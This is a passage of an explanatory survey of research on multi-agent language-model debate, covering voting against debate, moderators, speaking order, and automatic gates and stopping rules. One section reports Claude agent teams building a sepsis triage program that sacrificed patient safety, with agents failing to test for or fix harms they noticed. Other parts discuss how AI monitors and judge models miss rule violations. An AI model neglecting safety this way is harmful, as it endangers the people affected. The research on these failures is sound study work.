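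Outside evidence can also break the martingale. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from checking to the same kind of model, and shows that this evidence improves an agent's belief only if it favours the right answer more strongly than the agent already does. Suppose the agent with seven right balls out of ten runs some checks that add ten more balls, six of them right. It now has 13 right balls out of 20, so its belief in the right answer has fallen from 70% to 65%, even though the evidence was better than a coin flip.

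*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat the opening majority vote under certain conditions. Both proofs can be correct because they rest on different assumptions, so experiments are needed to determine which one describes actual language models.

### Debate and voting at equal cost

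*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024), an early broad test, compared debate with other methods on seven sets of questions, mostly using GPT-3.5. Debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, which takes the majority vote among independent answers from one model. Debate was also more sensitive to its settings.

One of those settings, how often the agents are told to agree, made a large difference. In a design by Liang and colleagues, a "devil" disputes an "angel's" answer before a judge. This was the weakest method on medical exam questions, but it became the best when Smit and colleagues told the devil to agree 90% of the time. On arithmetic puzzles written to mislead intuition, however, more disagreement helped. The 90% setting carried over to GPT-4 but not very well to Mixtral, so anyone using this design would probably have to tune it again for each model and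 type of question.

Choi and colleagues found that a vote among five agents beat debate on average across seven tests, even though the vote counted only the agents' opening answers and the debates went on to generate more. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the vote averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the best debate format and 72.1% for a single agent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. With both models, formats in which a central agent combined the answers did worse than a single agent.

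Much of the gap for Qwen comes from one test of simple arithmetic, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate format that did best overall scored 76%. Without that test, the two are level at about 73% with Qwen, and the vote still leads by about two points with Llama. These results are good evidence that the extra rounds wasted computing, but weaker evidence that discussion makes answers worse.

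Ferreira and colleagues made the fairer comparison, using nine answers each for debate and voting. Averaged over four tests and 23 models, accuracy was 80.4% for a single agent, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting. Voting was significantly better only on commonsense questions, by 2.3 points. *Think More or Read More?* reports a similar tie. Across six token budgets, results ranged from a 0.4-point lead for voting to a 0.7-point lead for debate, all within the margin of error.

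In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, debating agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one about twice as often as the reverse. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% with the opening answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat through five rounds. This doesn't look like a martingale, at least in the first exchange. But a larger vote, which spent the same computing on more independent answers, helped about as much as debate.

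Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Transcripts grow every round, and some became so long that the models had no room left to answer. The scoring program counted these blank answers as wrong. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before they fixed this and by less than 0.1 afterwards. Other experiments with long debates may have the same problem.

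### Agents that give in and agents that won't move

Equal average scores can hide many changes from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) counted these changes in groups of ten copies of a small model that answered hard mathematics and science questions over three rounds. They compared debate with *self-correction*, in which each agent revises its own answer without seeing the others' and the group then votes. Both methods produce the same number of answers, but debate used more than twice as many tokens because the agents also had to read each other's answers.

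Debate did not beat self-correction for any of the three models on either test. The worst case was Ministral-3-8B on mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, where debate scored 20.7%, self-correction 48.3% and a single agent 24.7%. After reading the others' work, agents with a right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time, while agents with a wrong answer corrected it 10.7% of the time. At least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote usually did not select it.

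That 70% figure is an outlier. Agents using the other models, and Ministral agents on the other test, abandoned between 6.9% and 21.4% of their right answers. The mathematics test also limited each reply to 350 tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 on the other test because the shorter one had caused Ministral to break the answer format. The short limit may explain part of the collapse, although the agents doing self-correction had the same limit.

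On the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 58.8% after debate and 61.0% after self-correction. They scored 63.2% after reading solutions to unrelated problems. During debate they corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and changed only 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones, but they apparently benefited from attempting the problem a second time, not from reading the other agents' answers.

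Agents can also fail by not changing their positions. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) had twelve agents play the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a murder suspect. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a unanimous verdict. GPT-4o jurors together changed about one vote per run, even when told to weigh all the evidence and update their position. Llama-4-Scout jurors changed two votes per run by default and six with that instruction.

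The experiment measured how stubborn the agents were, not how accurate, and its set-up encouraged them to be stubborn. Each agent had a character with biases and favourite arguments, and in 12 of the runs it also had an assigned starting vote. An agent that refused to change its mind may only have been following its assigned character. Ersoz suggests that heavier training on human feedback made GPT-4o more rigid, but the two models differ in many other ways and each condition had only three runs.

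The agents that gave in had no assigned persona and were told to revise an answer. Such details of the prompt may well determine whether a group conforms or deadlocks. In either case, the number of agents that change their minds is weak evidence of whether they should have.

### Where discussion does better

The best recent result for debate comes from Zhao and colleagues, in October 2026. They tested the small model Qwen3-4B on eight sets of questions, with the same budget for debate and voting. Debate averaged 74.8%, and a 20-answer vote averaged 71.6%. Most of that lead comes from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Over the other seven sets, debate led by only 0.8 points (78.3% against 77.5%). Discussion did not help an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B.

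Zhao and colleagues also offer a useful way to account for such results. They call the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the majority is wrong *recoverable headroom*. Debate's gain over the opening vote is then:

gain = outvoted right answers recovered + right answers nobody had at first − right majorities spoiled.

Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, the right answer is outvoted on 15, and no agent has it on the other 15. If discussion corrects six of the outvoted answers and finds one new answer, but turns four correct answers wrong, the score rises to 73. If it turns eight wrong instead, the score falls to 69. The vote already gets most of the questions right, so even a low rate of new errors among them can cancel a high rate of corrections among the rest.

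**Mixing models** should leave more room for improvement, since different models are less likely to share a mistake. This may be why discussion helped the mixed panels of judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. But across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote among nine answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. Debate beat the vote by 2.8 points in one arrangement, a team of four different models plus a second copy of the weakest, but only on the test of academic knowledge. With so many comparisons, that gain could be luck. The safer conclusion is that mixing models is a good idea and that a vote captures most of the benefit.

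**Choosing what agents read** is more promising, though less well tested. Estornell and Liu kept only a varied selection of answers that stayed close to the question, and had a model list and correct the errors in them before the next round. Compared with ordinary debate, this raised the accuracy of six copies of GPT-3.5 from 74% to 79% on school-level academic questions and from 63% to 69% on questions that invite common misconceptions. By the same comparison, Llama 3 rose from 33% to 48% on arithmetic, while Mistral barely changed on two of the four tests. They did not compare their method with a vote, and six agents debating for ten rounds generate enough answers for a very large one.

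The order in which agents answer also matters. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that placing the agents with the right answer last raised accuracy by more than 20 points in some cases. This requires knowing the right answer in advance, so their practical version places the agent whose answer has the most support last, which raised accuracy by roughly 1 to 10 points over ordinary debate. Such a large effect from order alone is also a reason for caution, because the arguments had not changed.

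Choi and colleagues also fed the result of a vote back into the discussion, as the ordering method does. In one version, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In another, it adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions improved on ordinary debate, but their best average accuracy with Qwen was about 76%, slightly below the plain vote. When the researchers instead locked in any right answer as soon as an agent gave it, the average rose above 82%. This requires an answer key, but it shows how much a reliable check on individual answers could improve accuracy.

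Agents could use less computing by voting first and debating only the questions where discussion is likely to help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate only slightly beat voting on average when both had the same computing limit, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Picking out the wins in advance would therefore be valuable. But the paper's selection method, which used only three opening answers, could find questions where debate was safe but not those where it was useful.

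## What does a moderator add?

The best evidence for moderators comes from a 2026 experiment in which a trained model decided when to end each debate and what the answer was. On average, it was five to seven points more accurate than a vote among the same debaters. There is much less support for a moderator's other jobs, such as keeping order and checking evidence, and ordinary code can do some of them. Some systems have never been run without their moderator, so its contribution is unknown.

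### Keeping the debate on topic

Language models that argue for many rounds tend to drift into agreement or small talk. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023), one model tried to persuade another of a controversial claim, sometimes with sound arguments and sometimes with fallacies. In longer debates, both sides tended to look for common ground or exchange pleasantries, even though the researchers had told the persuader not to "agree to disagree".

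Their solution was a master moderator with three assistants, all language models. One assistant checked whether the debater had accepted the claim, another whether the conversation was still on topic, and the third whether the two sides were just repeating courtesies to each other. After every round, the master moderator sent each assistant the relevant part of the transcript and used their reports to decide whether to end the debate.

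Payandeh and colleagues never ran the debates without these moderators, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. The master moderator also sometimes ended a debate too early or misreported the debater's position. The study's main result is that GPT-4 accepted 67% of claims when the persuader used fallacies and 37% when it argued logically, and both figures depend on the moderator's reports. Occasional random errors wouldn't produce such a large difference, but a moderator that misread one kind of debate more often could distort the difference.

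### Deciding who speaks when

Agents in a debate can take turns in random order, speak when a coordinator picks them, or all write at once. Motger and colleagues note that writing at once reduces the influence of order but means that someone has to reconcile the conflicting answers.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured that influence in *When Order Matters*. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. Across ten pairings of models and four multiple-choice tests, the group was right 68.8% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Speaking order had a much larger effect on whose answer the group chose. When the two sides started with different answers and the group chose one of them, it chose the stronger model's 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last.

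Because only the order changed, this comparison isolates the effect of one thing a moderator controls. But a moderator can use the result only if it knows which debater is stronger, and there may be an easier fix. When Xu and colleagues kept the stronger model last but told it to be less agreeable, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, recovering most of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, that answers placed last had the most influence. But they rearranged answers that the agents had already written. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, later speakers read the first speaker's answer before writing their own, so the first answer could shape what they wrote.

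The order in which models answer can also make a debate look more settled than it is. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models decide who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 66% of the disputes, and GPT-4.1 later changed its verdict on only 3%. When Claude answered first, they agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they did so about 40% of the time.

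GPT-4.1 therefore seemed stubborn in one format and compliant in the other. These disputes have no right answers, so the experiment measures conformity, not accuracy. Still, a moderator that ends a debate as soon as everyone agrees could easily take deference as evidence that the answer is correct. Having all debaters write their first answers at the same time avoids much of this problem, and a fixed rule can require this without a moderator's judgement.

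Code may be better than a model at enforcing turns. *ARGSBASE*, by Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026), is a website where a person discusses a question with two language models while a third moderates. No participant may speak twice in a row, and the person must get a turn at least once every three turns. The moderator struggled to enforce all the rules, so Turkstra and colleagues moved some of them into code and left the model to choose a speaker only when no rule determined who went next. The coordinator in Carro and colleagues' human groups likewise worked from prepared messages. Twelve users found the site easy to use and said it helped them consider several perspectives, but nobody tested whether they reached better conclusions.

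### Restricting moves and evidence

*From Debate to Deliberation*, by Prakash (2026), describes a much stricter system called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI). Four agents with different roles discuss a problem in stages, and every contribution must be one of 14 types of move, such as "propose", "challenge", "clarify" or "update". Code rejects any contribution that doesn't fit and prompts the agent to try again.

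The agents first submit their ideas privately. After that, a new idea can enter the debate only if it differs materially from the existing ones, could plausibly beat them, comes with evidence and arrives before a cutoff round. If the agents still disagree when the rounds run out, a fixed series of tie-breaking rules determines the choice. The moderator here is mostly a program, though one of the agents, the Integrator, helps combine the ideas and can break a final tie.

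Prakash tested DCI on 45 open-ended tasks, such as designing software or analysing a policy. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 10, so the scores measure how good the answers looked to that model, not whether they were correct. DCI averaged 8.24, free debate among four agents 7.75, and a single agent 8.84.

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI beat free debate by a statistically significant 0.95 points. More than half of that lead came from ten software-design tasks on which free debate did very badly. Without them, the lead is about half a point. On the five routine tasks, DCI scored 5.39, far below free debate's 8.58. DCI did best on five tasks that required combining partial information from several perspectives, scoring 9.56 to the single agent's 9.25.

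There is no good evidence that the typed moves caused any of these gains. The system scored 8.32 without them and 8.61 without the assigned roles, and neither score was significantly different from the full version's. The reduced versions ran on only 25 tasks, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Prakash did not separately test the rule for admitting new ideas. On five tasks where new evidence arrived late, DCI scored 9.24, above free debate (8.45) but below the single agent (9.60).

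DCI may be more useful for its records. In 98% of sessions it produced a minority report with the dissenting positions and the reasons for them, and no other method produced any. A reviewer could use the report to see which positions the group had overruled.

### Choosing the next kind of move

A moderator can also help debaters decide what to do next. In *Analyze–Compose–Execute*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, two debaters each give an answer with a list of reasons. An observer that takes no part in the argument compares the lists, marks where they agree and differ, and decides whether the discussion should continue.

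Each debater then chooses to borrow from the other's answer, rethink the question alone or keep its own answer, and it can also comment on the other's work. For example, if the two answers match and only a few reasons differ, a debater might revise just those reasons.

With GPT-3.5 on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, this method averaged 61.0%, while four debate formats with fixed procedures averaged between 50.2% and 52.5%. On four of the tasks, Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the system:

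| Version | Average accuracy on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8% |
| Without the observer's analysis | 39.8% |
| With random moves | 33.9% |
| The four fixed formats | 38.1% to 40.8% |

Varying the moves does not help by itself, since random moves did worse than any fixed routine. The observer's comparison seems to matter a great deal, because without it the system did no better than the fixed formats. But the same part of the system also controls when it stops, so losing that control may explain some of the drop.

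Gu and colleagues did not compare their method with a single agent or a plain vote. The list of reasons may also have helped even without the moderation. The largest gain over the best fixed format, from 36.2% to 65.9%, was on multi-step arithmetic problems, where models usually do better when they write out the steps.

### Ruling on the answer

One of the fixed formats in that comparison was the angel-and-devil debate before a judge, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023. They designed it because a single model that keeps revising its own work tends to get stuck on its first idea. A second model told to disagree should raise the objections the first one misses, and the judge keeps the debate from going on indefinitely.

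The format averaged 52.1% on the 23 tasks, slightly better than the 50.2% for agents that read and revised one another's answers. Gu and colleagues point out that if both debaters start with a wrong answer and only defend it, the judge has no correct answer to choose.

The judge in this design is an ordinary model given instructions. *Meta-Moderator*, by Hu and colleagues, instead trains a model to decide when the debate ends and to give the answer. This moderator sees only the question and the latest round, so it misses anything from earlier rounds that the debaters don't repeat. It can't choose a speaker, ask for evidence or write a summary, and it has to answer after at most five rounds.

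To train it, Hu and colleagues ran debates on 500 school mathematics problems and 500 questions of academic knowledge, and saved each round as a separate example. For each example, the moderator produced eight possible decisions. The training program scored them and made the decisions with above-average scores more likely. A decision could earn points in three ways:

- It followed the required format.
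- It stopped when at least one debater had the right answer, or continued when neither did.
- It stopped and gave the right answer.

The training program used an answer key, but the moderator doesn't have one when it runs. It has to learn to tell from the text alone when a debate probably contains the right answer and which debater has it.

Hu and colleagues tested the moderator on three sets of mathematics problems, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and the test of academic knowledge. They used two small models, each of which served as both the debaters and the moderator. The averages in the table give the five tests equal weight.

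| How the system reaches its answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Tokens per question (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent reasoning step by step | 52.8% | 51.7% | 460 |
| Debate, then a vote | 52.0% | 53.5% | 15,400 |
| Debate with an untrained judge | 52.8% | 58.1% | 13,000 |
| Debate with the moderator before training | 52.7% | 56.5% | 12,100 |
| Debate with the trained moderator | 57.3% | 60.8% | 7,000 |

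All the debates followed the same protocol, so this experiment isolates the moderator's effect better than the others do. Telling a model to act as moderator barely improved Llama's results, and a larger gain appeared only after the moderator was trained. The trained moderator also improved Llama's results on all three tests left out of its training.

With only two debaters, the vote was a weak baseline because it couldn't settle disagreements. But when Hu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with three debaters, the trained moderator still averaged 56.2%, compared with 50.0% for the vote.

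Most of the improvement came from the moderator rejecting fewer right answers that debaters had proposed. Before training, the Llama moderator gave a wrong final answer on 185 of 2,083 questions even though a debater had proposed the right one. After training, this happened 45 times. In one multiple-choice question, both debaters correctly chose "friendship", but the untrained moderator let them continue. One debater then argued that no option quite fitted and switched to "luxury", which the moderator accepted. The trained moderator ended the debate while both debaters still chose "friendship".

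Hu and colleagues also conclude that their moderator makes a right answer more likely to come up in the debate, but this was true on only two of the five tests. Across all five, the number of questions on which a right answer came up fell slightly, from 1,404 to 1,362, perhaps because the debates ended sooner.

They then tested the decisions of when to stop and what to answer separately, again with Llama. When every debate lasted three rounds and the trained moderator only gave the answer, accuracy was 51.9%. When the moderator only decided when to stop, accuracy was 52.3% if a vote chose the answer and 54.1% if an untrained judge did. Accuracy reached 57.3% only when the trained moderator made both decisions. One possible reason is that training rewarded answers only in debates that the moderator had chosen to end, so it may have learned to stop when it could tell which agent was right.

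### Making one agent responsible

Debaters and judges can each assume that someone else has checked a claim. *Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), studied this kind of failure in teams of Claude models that built software or wrote consulting proposals. The teams had a coordinator and several ways for agents to criticise one another, though they did not hold debates.

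In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to do both, so the results showed which goal the agents gave up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs built by a manager and eight coders had a safety score (the share of sepsis cases caught) 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and five points or less with the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

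Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they did notice harm they were less likely to fix it. Most ways of adding discussion or oversight did not reliably help:

- Having the coders review one another's work did not close the gap. Neither did dedicated reviewers or review by the manager.
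- A rule that coders must report safety concerns to the manager did not close it either.
- A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but not reliably across tasks.
- A named safety lead, who could change any file, helped more than these, though not with every model.
- A safety specification that the manager wrote and shared beforehand gave smaller and less consistent gains.

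Combining the lead with the specification worked best. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent with every model. It worked nearly as well on the news task, though Opus 4.6 teams stayed eight points behind. An independent "ethics lead" also helped Opus 4.1 teams write more ethical consulting proposals.

The two measures seem to work differently. Whether agents tested the sepsis program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification probably just made the agents more cautious. These percentages are statistical associations based on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, so they don't prove what caused either benefit.

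The result suggests that a debate moderator with a general duty to coordinate may not be enough. A better approach might be to give one agent a specific job, such as checking every quotation, and the power to act on what it finds. But nobody has tested this in a debate, and the best teams mostly just matched a single agent, which needs no moderator.

### The case against moderators

A moderator can also be wrong, and it may make the same mistakes as the debaters. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, the moderator and the debaters started as the same model, so they were probably wrong about many of the same things. A moderator from another model family might avoid some of these mistakes. When a small Llama model moderated debates between larger Qwen models, it beat a vote by an average of 0.6 points with one Qwen model and 9.7 points with a larger one.

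The second figure is hard to interpret. Working alone, the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on MATH500, one of the three sets of mathematics problems (37.8% against 44.0%). This suggests the scoring program may have marked some right answers wrong because of their format. If so, the trained moderator may have gained partly by writing answers in a format the program accepted.

A moderator also creates a single point of failure. A vote among three debaters can still be right if one of them is wrong, but a moderator's wrong ruling is final unless someone reviews it. Longer procedures also have more steps where mistakes can start. Prakash found that a malformed output early in a DCI session sometimes spoiled all the later stages.

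Even a moderator that never rules on the answer can influence it by controlling what others read. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested a system in which a trained component chooses which other agents' answers each debater sees. Removing it reduced accuracy more than removing any other part. This shows that good selection can help, but a biased moderator could use the same power to hide the best objection. The moderator built by Hu and colleagues is safer in this respect because it can't filter or rewrite anything, although it still controls when the debate ends. Giving the judge the full transcript would limit the damage from a bad summary, but the transcript may be too long for the judge to read.

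Finally, the gains may come from extra computation. DCI used about 25 times as many tokens as free debate and 62 times as many as a single agent, so even its lead over free debate may not be due to its rules. This objection doesn't apply to the speaking-order experiment, where both versions had the same number of turns. Nor does it explain the trained moderator's lead over other kinds of debate, since with Llama, debate with the trained moderator used about half as many tokens as debate with a vote.

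But the trained moderator still used about 15 times as many tokens as a single agent reasoning step by step. On school mathematics problems, it used ten times as many and was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the single agent. To see whether training alone explained the gain, Hu and colleagues trained a single agent on the same questions, and it averaged only 47.4%. But that agent used a plain prompt and solved 4.6% of the MATH500 problems, while an untrained agent told to reason step by step solved 33.6%. They did not test a trained agent that also reasoned step by step, or a vote among 15 independent answers, which would have used about as many tokens as the moderated debate.

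## What can fast automatic checks do while a debate runs?

Fast automatic checks can enforce the form of a debate and sometimes end it early without much loss of accuracy, but there is little evidence that they make the final answer more accurate. Most experiments tested one kind of check at a time, and several involved no debate.

### The reflex loop

A reflex thread is a loop that checks each new statement for a trigger and acts if it finds one, unless the moderator overrules it. In the invented debate about Sweden, the trigger was a quotation with no exact match in the article. The moderator could have overruled the block if, for example, the only mismatch was a curly apostrophe.

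Being able to overrule a check matters more when its action is drastic. A check that wrongly attaches a note to a statement does little harm. One that wrongly sends a statement back wastes some computing, and one that wrongly ends the debate may prevent it from reaching the right answer. It seems sensible to let code take mild actions alone but have it ask a moderator or a person before drastic ones, though nobody seems to have compared such arrangements.

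The checks themselves take almost no time. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a monitor that took a median of seven microseconds per task, while the language model took 3.6 seconds.

Designers of robots and game-playing agents also pair fast processes with slow ones. The system in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025) has a fast solver, a slow solver and a module that chooses between them. When navigating a constrained environment, it made better decisions with less computing than either solver alone. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, a simple rule picked which objects to rescue from simulated fires, floods and storms. The rule saved 19% of the objects' value by itself and 37% when a language model checked its choices in the background, compared with 25% for the best language model working alone.

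In Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, a fast model played the video game Doom and a slower one stepped in when a trigger fired. The triggers included three unsure decisions in a row, commands that kept failing, and 15 seconds without reaching new ground. A debate could use similar triggers, such as a round with no new evidence. (None of Bailo's versions found the exit.)

Speed matters more for these systems than it does in a debate, because they all had to act. In the simulated fires, GPT-5 saved 73% of the objects' value when the simulation paused for it to think, and 35% when the fire kept burning. A debate can always pause, so better reasons than speed for using automatic checks there are that code takes little compute and applies a rule the same way every time.

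### Checks on form and rules

A *gate* is a check that a message must pass before anyone receives it. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) tested gates in a simulated sales negotiation. Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro each drafted a message to a sceptical investor, then voted on which to send. A language model wrote the investor's replies, but code decided whether the investor agreed to a meeting. The code searched the message for certain phrases, so the outcome did not depend on an AI judge's opinion.

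Nakatsu and Wang ran six versions of the system, five times each. The simplest had only the three agents. The second added a short list of sales rules and a model, called the director, that planned each message. The third added a second model, called the monitor, that compared the chosen draft with the rules. It also added a gate in code that rejected any message without a question mark, because the rules required every message to open with a question.

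Across all the versions that used the gate, it rejected 11 of 63 messages, and the agents fixed each one at the first attempt with one extra model call. The investor agreed to a meeting in none of the five runs without rules, one of the five with rules and a director, and two of the five that also had the monitor and gate. Differences that small could easily be luck, so it is hard to say whether the gate helped. The unsuccessful runs with rules used 17% to 38% more model calls than the runs without rules.

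The other three versions tested how to handle a deadlock. The investor demanded that the agents deal with a link to a confidentiality agreement, which the agents' rules forbade. The agents carried on without doing so, and code detected the deadlock in all 15 runs. In five runs, the negotiation ended there. In the other ten, the code deleted the agents' record of the conversation and sent a fixed message, and the investor agreed to a meeting every time.

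The test's design nearly guaranteed this result. The runs without recovery stopped as soon as the code detected the deadlock, so the agents had no chance to resolve it themselves. The fixed message contained every phrase that the investor's code required, so it would have worked whether or not anyone deleted the conversation. Nakatsu and Wang acknowledge that their test has a known solution. A debate has no secret phrase that settles it, so the test mainly shows that code can recognise a stalled exchange and intervene.

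In five of the ten recoveries, a model first tried to write the message itself. The AI monitor approved four of the five drafts, but a check in code rejected all five for lacking a required phrase. The instructions had left out one of the requirements, which weakens this as evidence against AI monitors. The check was also stricter than the investor's own code, so some of the rejected drafts might have worked. Still, when a rule can be written as code, it is safer to check it that way.

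Many debate rules can't be written that way. Judging whether a debater has answered the question, for instance, takes a language model, and its verdict may depend on how many other rules it considers at the same time. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 exchanges between a user and an AI system, along with 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each model judged the exchanges against all the rules together and against each rule alone.

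The models found fewer violations when they were given the whole list of rules than when they were given one rule at a time. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly on 65% to 79% of the rules, nearly always in this direction. In one exchange, an AI system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57.

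The two methods also disagreed more often as the list of rules grew. Their overall verdicts differed on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Making the model give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced the disagreement for three models but increased it for two.

This suggests that a moderator should run one check per rule instead of giving a model the whole rulebook. However, Liao and colleagues did not test debates, and they had no answer key, so the stricter verdicts may include more false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless statements, independently of the others. Two checks would flag 4% of harmless statements, and 57 would flag 68%. This effect could explain some of the growing disagreement. Separate checks are therefore most attractive for a short list of important rules.

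### Interrupting a speaker

In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), the listener can cut the speaker off partway through a message, whereas a gate acts only once the message is complete. After every 16 tokens of the speaker's text, the listener decides whether to interrupt.

In one of the three tasks, two debaters argued over 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The moderator could cut off the first debater to hear the second, or cut off the second and give a verdict.

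To train the listener, the researchers took a conversation, let it continue from several possible interruption points, and recorded how long each continuation was and whether it succeeded. Points where interrupting shortened the conversation without making success less likely became training examples labelled "yes", and the rest were labelled "no". The listener thus learned to recognise when it had heard enough, which is different from noticing that a speaker has broken a rule. Its decision is also only loosely a reflex, since it comes from a language model, although a one-word answer leaves little room to deliberate.

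The table shows the debate results for two sizes of moderator, with the average number of tokens that all the agents generated.

| How the debate ran | Smaller moderator (8B) | Larger moderator (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 52.0%, 1,531 tokens | 64.7%, 1,617 tokens |
| No interruptions, concise debaters | 52.3%, 829 tokens | 65.7%, 847 tokens |
| Untrained moderator may interrupt | 53.7%, 1,690 tokens | 65.3%, 1,707 tokens |
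| Trained moderator may interrupt | 58.3%, 782 tokens | 65.7%, 806 tokens |

Training the moderator cut the amount of text by about half without lowering accuracy, but that was only 5% to 6% less text than when the debaters were told to be concise. The smaller moderator's accuracy rose by six points, but its scores had standard deviations of five to nine points, so the rise may be noise. An accuracy of 52% is also barely better than guessing between two answers, which means the moderator was hardly able to use the debate and interrupting it couldn't lose much information.

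Without training, the models interrupted too early. When scheduling meetings, an untrained listener interrupted after the first piece of a message 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had almost four pieces. It then had to ask for what it had missed, and the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to 15. In a word-guessing game, GPT-4o usually rated its understanding as good or full even when its guess was wrong.

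The trained listener made some of the same mistakes. It sometimes cut a speaker off after the words "the previous answer is incorrect" and missed the correction that followed. It also received the start time of an available slot but not the end time. In a debate, the lost words could be a source or an important qualification, and speakers in this system cannot refuse an interruption. A moderator could reduce the risk by letting debaters finish their sentences.

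### Stopping when everyone agrees

An automatic check can also act between rounds, by ending the debate or sending the question to a person. Hu and colleagues trained a model to decide when to stop, but a fixed rule takes less compute and is easier to inspect.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that stopping a debate once all the agents agree is fast but unreliable. Depending on the subject, debates lasted an average of 1.36 to 1.81 rounds, and when agreement ended a debate before the final round, the answer was right 67.9% to 94.9% of the time. The rule ends a debate whether the agents reached the same answer independently or deferred to one another.

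### Adding up the evidence

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses a more careful rule, the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test adds up evidence from each round and stops the debate once there is enough.

Suppose that all the agents agree in 70% of rounds when the group is heading for the right answer, and in 40% of rounds when it is heading for a wrong one. A round of agreement is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely if the group is heading for the right answer. The test adds the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 0.56, to a running total called the *log-likelihood ratio*. A round of disagreement adds ln(0.3/0.6), about −0.69.

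The user chooses two error rates. One, α, is the chance of accepting an answer when the group is wrong, and the other, β, is the chance of giving up when it is right. The debate stops with an answer when the total reaches

log((1 − β)/α),

which is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, if both error rates are 5%. Five agreeing rounds add up to 2.80, just short of the limit, and six add up to 3.36. So the debate needs six agreeing rounds in a row. If the total falls to −2.94 instead, which takes five rounds of disagreement, the test reports that the group isn't converging, and the system can pass the question to a person.

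This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent once we know whether the group is right. Agents that copy one another violate that assumption. In the extreme case, the agents agree in the first round and then repeat themselves. The next five rounds contain no new evidence, but the test adds 0.56 for each of them. It treats six agreeing rounds as 29 times as likely if the group is right as if it is wrong, when the true ratio is still 1.75. A group heading for a wrong answer agrees in the first round 40% of the time, so the test would accept a wrong answer in 40% of such debates instead of 5%.

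Morandi simulated a milder version, in which each round's result was correlated with the one before. A correlation of 0.6 raised the two error rates from about 1.5% and 1.7% to 6.5% and 7.2%, only slightly above the 5% target. But the results in these simulated debates were much more informative, and the debates lasted fewer than three rounds on average, so repeated evidence had little time to accumulate.

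The real experiment used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters. After each round, Claude Opus 4.6 scored how closely their answers agreed, from 0 to 1, so a debate could end as soon as agreement was strong. Each debate had at most eight rounds.

| Method | School mathematics | Academic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
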